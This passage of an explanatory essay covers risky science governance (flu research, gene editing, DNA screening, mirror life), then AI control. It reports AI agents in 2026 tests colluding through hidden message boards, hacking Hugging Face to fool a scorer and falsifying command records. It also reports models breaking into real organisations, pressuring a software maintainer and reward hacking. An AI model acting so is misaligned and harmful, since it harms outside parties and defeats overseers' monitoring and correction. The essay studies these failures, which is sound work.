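Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own. But his figure is right only if the protections fail independently, and nobody should trust any human organisation to be as reliable as the figure implies.

The benefit needed to justify the research depends on which estimate is right. The world has had four flu pandemics since 1900 that almost certainly began naturally, which implies a chance of about 3% a year. If ten laboratories did this work at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, they would add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to that yearly chance. For the research to prevent as many deaths as it was expected to cause, its findings would have to prevent between a thirtieth and a third of natural pandemics, assuming that both kinds were equally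 deadly. At Fouchier's rate, almost any benefit would be enough.

Humans have probably caused one flu pandemic, in 1977. The strain was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, and many scientists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody had made it more dangerous, so the pandemic provides little evidence about enhanced viruses in particular, but it does show that a research mistake can spread a virus worldwide. Supporters of enhancing viruses have not yet been able to point to a pandemic that the research prevented. The case for enhancing the most dangerous viruses is therefore weak, but that does not justify rules so vague that they also deter ordinary virology.

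### The gene-edited children of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Their father carried HIV, and he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The edit was unnecessary because clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on HIV. His own data suggested that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people, and that the change was not the same in every cell. A third child with edited DNA was born later.

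The experiment went ahead despite an international consensus against it. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him not to proceed, but none raised the alarm in public. There was no agreed place to report it. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. China later made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime, with up to seven years in prison.

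In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium in which countries would pledge not to allow gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, showed that the use was justified and had broad support at home. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, did not sign. Governments never adopted the plan as a treaty, but a 2020 survey of national policies found that most countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so.

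In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene therapy industry and its scientists called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that sell gene treatments. The same month, doctors in Philadelphia announced they had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a CRISPR therapy designed for his own rare mutation. The therapy edited cells in his liver, so he should not pass the change on. Companies that hope to sell such treatments have a commercial reason to distance them from embryo editing, since another scandal could damage the whole field.

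### Companies that want to edit embryos

Investors were by then putting money into embryo editing. In 2025 Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, founded a company that she first called the Manhattan Project. Bootstrap Bio, another start-up, hopes to offer edited embryos to parents. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says that it will not start a pregnancy unless research shows that the method is safe.

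The companies argue that correcting a mutation once, in an embryo, would spare a child and all its descendants from disease. Most couples at risk already have an easier option, which is to test embryos made by IVF and implant a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease, so the chance that all of five embryos are affected is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. Only editing would help couples in which both partners have the same recessive disease, because all their embryos would inherit it, but such couples are rare.

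So the medical market is small, as it was for cloning. It would be much larger if parents wanted to lower a child's risk of heart disease or choose its height or intelligence, though these depend on many genes whose combined effects nobody understands well. He Jiankui's case is also a reason not to rely on professional disapproval alone. One scientist with a few colleagues got round it, and a company with investors and a choice of countries could do so more easily.

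### Checking orders for DNA

People who want to work with a gene often buy it from a company, which builds the DNA from a sequence they send and mails it to them. This gives biology a point of control it otherwise lacks. Companies have used it voluntarily since 2009, when the largest suppliers formed a consortium and agreed on a common procedure. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Jason Gammack, who runs one such company, describes how suppliers screen orders. The supplier compares the order with databases of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

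Screening costs money and delays orders, so suppliers that skip it can win business from those that screen. Gammack therefore wants the government to regulate his industry. A federal framework was to require grant-holders to buy from suppliers that screen, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it.

They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Its main requirements, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets them out, are these:

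- Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of the genetic code, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Until now companies have mostly vouched for themselves.
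- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised.

The last requirement matters because a laboratory that owns such a machine does not need to order DNA from anyone. Bostrom suggested that a few monitored companies supply all DNA as a service, which would have avoided the problem because customers would not own the machines. The government has instead tried to build the check into the machines.

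The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only federally funded research. It does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and it has no force abroad. It also excludes machines already in use, which worries Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money for the work.

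Suppliers that serve both public and private customers may well screen everyone, because that is easier than running two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American rules could spread in a similar way, as foreign suppliers adopt them to keep American customers. Neither effect applies to a supplier that sells only to private buyers. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one in January 2026, and the large American suppliers support legislation of this kind. An open letter demanding compulsory screening drew support from people who rarely agree about technology, including the heads of the main AI laboratories and AI sceptics, according to GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

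Screening would probably work best against people with limited skill who depend on suppliers. It would do little against a government with its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union had. Gronvall calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or not.

### Can AI help an amateur?

Many of the letter's signatories worry that AI will supply the skill that amateurs lack. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on the bomb suggests that it may not, because much laboratory skill is tacit and a chatbot can only describe it. The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them tasks that modelled work with viruses. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also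 use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of AI, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate. There were some hints that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the rate, to 2.6.

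The result is good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about today's AI. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with a 2026 model, so the main public evidence about those models is the system cards that developers publish with each release. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology, the level at which it thinks a model could give people with basic training real help in creating known biological threats. In June, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon.

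These statements are consistent with the trial's results. Anthropic was writing about capable teams, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, and OpenAI applied its label as a precaution. But companies test their own products and set their own thresholds, and written tests of a model cannot show what a person will manage to do in a laboratory with its help. Repeating the trial with current models and several times as many people would provide better evidence than more written tests.

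American policy on AI in biology is still mostly monitoring. The July 2026 ban exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new microbes, unless it involves a country or institution on the government's list of concern. The ban also applies once a scientist plans to make what was designed. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a group led by the White House science office will follow developments.

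### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each, building their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades.

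In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not detect a mirror bacterium in time to fight it off. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it. Many nutrients would be the wrong shape for it to use, but the scientists thought a sturdy one could live on the rest. If it escaped, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species.

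Several of the scientists who gave the warning had previously hoped to create mirror organisms, but their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their warning is more credible because it went against their own research interests. It still rests on inference, and British government advisers have pointed out that the mirror structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it less able to infect cells.

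The group thought in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates ten to 30 years. A strategy from the research institute RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that governments should act before then. The first mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain, so the usual approach of letting research proceed and tightening the rules when trouble appears could come too late. RAND also expects few reliable warning signs. It wants the United States to begin by negotiating with China and other scientific powers, because an agreement among allies alone could start a race to create mirror life.

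Stopping now would be easy in some respects. No industry depends on mirror organisms, much as the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use in 1949, and no army is known to want them. But some of the research leading up to them could be useful in medicine. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly and tends not to mount an immune response to them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Chemists can build small ones directly, but large ones are difficult. A mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins could produce large ones cheaply, but it would also be one of the main components of a mirror cell.

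A ban that covered such components would therefore also block useful medicine, while one that covered only the finished organism would let scientists complete nearly every step toward making it. Most advocates of a ban want to keep mirror molecules legal and forbid anything that can reproduce. That leaves it unclear how to treat the protein-making machinery, which falls between the two. Reviewing these intermediate steps case by case seems better than banning or allowing them all, because the danger is probably still ten years off and the knowledge gained could show whether the British doubts are justified.

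American policy already works roughly this way for federally funded research. A footnote to the July 2026 rules classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so agencies cannot pay for it. Work that might lead to a mirror organism goes to the review body if experts think the chance is more than trivial, a threshold that would spare ordinary drug chemistry from review. Other countries would need similar rules because of the unilateralist's curse: a single laboratory that disbelieved the warning would be enough to create the danger.

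## Machines that act on their own: the control problem in AI, 1960 to today

An AI agent chooses its own steps and has something like a plan. When a step fails, it tries others, which may include some its owner would have forbidden. A bomb has no plan, though people can steal it or set it off by accident. An escaped mirror bacterium might spread without anyone's help, but like a bomb, it would not look for a way around the people trying to stop it.

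### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him. Wiener concluded that a machine could outdo its designer, and so surprise him. He also pointed out that a computer may finish acting before its operators understand what it is doing, too late for them to correct it. He therefore advised them to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

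Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. But Wiener's argument does not require the machine to have a will, because the problem he describes comes from what people put in. Samuel's reply is also weaker today because engineers no longer write most of a system's rules. They adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well, and they cannot tell in advance from those numbers how it will behave.

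In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People now call such a hypothetical machine a superintelligence.

### Why a machine might resist the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned Wiener's warning into a criticism of how engineers build AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that they usually give a machine a fixed objective and then make the machine as good as possible at achieving it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out, and a more capable machine will do more damage to whatever was left out.

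Such a machine also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death or wish for power. If its only objective is to fetch coffee, it cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so preventing that helps it achieve its objective.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues analyzed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine has a plan but does not know its value to people, *U*. Going ahead is worth the average of *U*, and switching itself off is worth zero. The machine can also wait for a person who will approve the plan if *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, which is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or zero, waiting is at least as good as either alternative.

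The result depends on how unsure the machine is and how well the person judges. In this example, a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −30.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Going ahead | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

A machine that is more than about 96% confident does better by ignoring the fallible judge, so the method offers little protection against a machine that is both confident and wrong. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in 2018, showing that mistakes in how engineers program the machine's uncertainty can remove its reason to obey. Developers also do not build today's leading models this way.

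### More points for a worse answer

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model therefore learns to score well, but the score may be a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it was training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model learned to get a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

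Suppose the scoring rule gives 10 points for a correct answer and one point for each admitted limitation. A careful answer that is right 80% of the time and has one useful caveat scores 9 on average, while a careless answer that is right 60% of the time and has six stock caveats scores 12. Training will favour the careless answer, although it is wrong twice as often and its reader cannot tell which caveat matters. Engineers call this reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the rewards.

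### Three ways to lose control

Misuse is the most familiar failure. A person asks an obedient system for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and the system provides it. The danger comes from the user, so developers block certain requests and limit who can use their strongest models.

A system can also pursue the wrong goal, or the right goal by unacceptable means, even when its user intends no harm. Blocking malicious users does not prevent this. Developers have to change how the system behaves, which they call alignment, or restrict what it can access.

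People can also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another because the machine is faster or usually right, until they can no longer check its work or manage without it. This can happen without any single failure or disobeyed instruction, so there may be no moment when anyone raises an alarm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented example of a wrong goal comes from OpenAI's July 2026 run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment.

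METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents had been given impossible tasks, because in roughly 30 to 40% of the programs nobody could reach the flag through the intended flaw. Those agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and some were assigning work to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data.

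The agents could have had full marks on the first night without doing any of this. Within hours they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because it would help the group. Some sacrificed their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified the record of a command they ran, though every case it found was a small test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds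 that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. On 4 July their traffic crashed the software store, and OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and wiped the store. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within about a day the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged missing several earlier signs. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

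The investigators' counts are more reliable than their account of motives. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

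### Tests that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to find out the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

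In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused to approve the change. AISI found no real harm but said that several attempts failed only because someone was alert. Some nuclear false alarms were likewise contained because one officer doubted them.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used. The set-up was also faulty, because in some runs AISI had worded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the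 task properly.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

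Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one break-in, by the same formula used for repeated nuclear risks. The rate may well be higher among runs that actually had internet access, since the 141,006 include every run that could have had it.

Anthropic then tested its first explanation, and withdrew it in September. Anthropic (2026) restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence in front of them:

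- **Mythos 5** had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
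- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real. In most repeats it carried on, so the good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted ambiguous evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 was roughly the confident, mistaken machine that Russell's method does little to protect against. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring programs into accepting that the target was simulated. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the scene was simulated, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

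A separate experiment supports the idea that bad scoring rules can cause this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released did so to the same degree.

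In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found one more break-in, from January, that it had missed in its first review. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also found no sign that its models had worked together, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. So far, collusion on the scale of the Hugging Face attack is known only from OpenAI's agents.

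### What the companies stopped

Both companies used the control they had over their own work, and stopped some of it.

| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | About a month |
| July–August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
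| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

During its April freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of its training tasks. OpenAI used its summer pause to extend automatic monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work.

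OpenAI had to pause training a second time despite the new monitoring. On 25 September it disclosed that some of its agents, while searching US government websites over the summer, had gone beyond their instructions, for example by reposting public information elsewhere. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company halted training hours after the disclosure. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again. It later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

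Before resuming frontier model training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood, disclosed another flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but that neither group has verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

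Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best example of control working as intended, since most of the other stoppages came after something had gone wrong. The stoppages were all voluntary and mostly short, and the company that paused also decided when it was safe to resume.

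Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

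The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Truman reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. But every company in a close race can make this argument, so the exception applies exactly when a pledge would matter most. Anthropic's pauses that summer show that it can still stop work without the pledge, though none of them halted its development as a whole.

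### Handing over the research

The rules that AI companies write for themselves depend on someone noticing when a model has become more dangerous. On 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR published two relevant reports on Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI is speeding up AI development, and so how much of that work people are handing over.

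Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined measure of ability have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and progress has clearly not become 12 times as fast. METR found that people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant, but saw signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more.

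People might begin to lose control gradually by handing the checking of work to AI. If a team's output rises fivefold and its reviewers work the same hours, they have only a fifth as much time to check each piece of work. They will probably ask AI to do the checking. OpenAI already expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and the Hugging Face investigators needed AI to read their evidence. Delegation may still be the best choice, since automatic monitors can watch far more activity than people can. But it becomes more dangerous when the monitor has the same faults as the system it watches.

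METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise of a report, within weeks, on where the company stands against its own policy. Szilard gave a similar reason for secrecy in 1939, and secrecy also made outside checking harder when the Manhattan Project studied whether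 a bomb could ignite the air.

### Are these just security failures?

Sceptics can explain most of the 2026 incidents without assuming a new kind of danger. People told the agents to hack, turned off the filters, set some tasks that nobody could solve and left connections open by mistake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI largely by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and giving each system no more access than it needs.

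Anthropic believes that properly sealing the test environments, a familiar precaution, would have prevented all of its incidents. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. The government website incidents are a reason not to rely too much on that view, because OpenAI's agents were apparently gathering information, not taking a hacking test.

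But the incidents can be both security failures and alignment failures. Weak security explains how an agent got out, but not why it continued after recognising that it was out of bounds. Security is also harder to maintain when the agent keeps testing it. One of the investigators, in a personal post on the EA Forum, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, possibly the last. A commenter there suggested a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. This explanation is close to what Russell predicted, and it is worrying even though it involves no malice.

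### Is superintelligence too far off to matter?

Other sceptics think machines able to escape human control altogether are unlikely or a long way off. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that a machine would not have these drives unless someone built them in. LeCun also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

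Russell used the coffee-fetching machine to answer the argument about evolution, and the July agents add some evidence for his answer. Nobody had built in a wish to recruit allies or tamper with records, but many of the agents did both to pass a test. There is less support for fears of a complete loss of control. The agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one. Their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict, and people could still lock them out by revoking their access.

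Nobody knows when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive, and METR's finding that progress has nearly doubled in speed at one company does not settle the question. But Wiener's warning applies to any machine that acts faster than its operators can understand and correct it, whether or not it is cleverer than people in every way. In July, hundreds of agents spent two days inside another company's systems before anyone shut them out.

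## Governing AI by the nuclear example, 2023 to today

No government licensed or inspected the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI decided when to resume training. Most proposals for outside control of AI companies borrow from the control of nuclear weapons, and the heads of these companies use the comparison too. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself with Leo Szilard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when people ask how to regulate AI. These examples come from a September 2026 essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, available in Russian as Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* and in a Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. According to the essay, the comparison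 makes the nuclear record look better than it is and hides how much harder AI is to control.

### Four borrowed plans

Altman and two colleagues published the best-known plan in May 2023, in an OpenAI post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed an international authority to oversee only projects above some threshold of capability or compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. Tracking chips and electricity would help it find undeclared projects. Companies could start complying voluntarily before governments made the rules law. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed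 to the IAEA as a model.

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear one. The IAEA compares a country's accounts with material that inspectors can measure, and eight kilograms of missing plutonium means much the same thing everywhere. AI inspectors could count chips, but they would also have to judge whether a model was dangerous, and there is no agreed way to measure that. In 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the same models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

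Others want a ban on developing superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is a few lines long and does not specify how the ban would be enforced.

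In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe how governments might enforce a ban on superintelligence, which they believe would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. Under their treaty, governments would move advanced chips into data centres that inspectors could watch, and would outlaw research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. If a country went ahead anyway, the others would warn it, and would finally sabotage or bomb its data centre, even at the risk of war. As in the 1946 plan for uranium mines, inspectors enforcing the limit on chips would not have to prove a motive.

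In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a bargain called Chips for Peace, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. As Hatz summarises it, member states would regulate the most powerful AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from states that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar scheme based on the NPT, in which only states with strong enough regulation could have powerful chips.

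O'Keefe's bargain could avoid one flaw in Eisenhower's. Once India had its Canadian reactor, the suppliers could not take it back. A country sharing AI could rent out computing time instead of selling the chips, and cut off any user who broke the rules. But renting would make the offer less attractive, because users would depend permanently on the suppliers' goodwill. Hatz reports a related criticism, that a club of advanced countries would deepen the division between haves and have-nots, as critics say the NPT did.

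In January 2025, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, days before companies had to comply. Some analysts oppose international limits altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why so many states are investing in it.

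The fourth plan borrows from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training, then attack the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell ordinary projects from dangerous ones. A companion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent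 AI*, advises Washington to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival projects.

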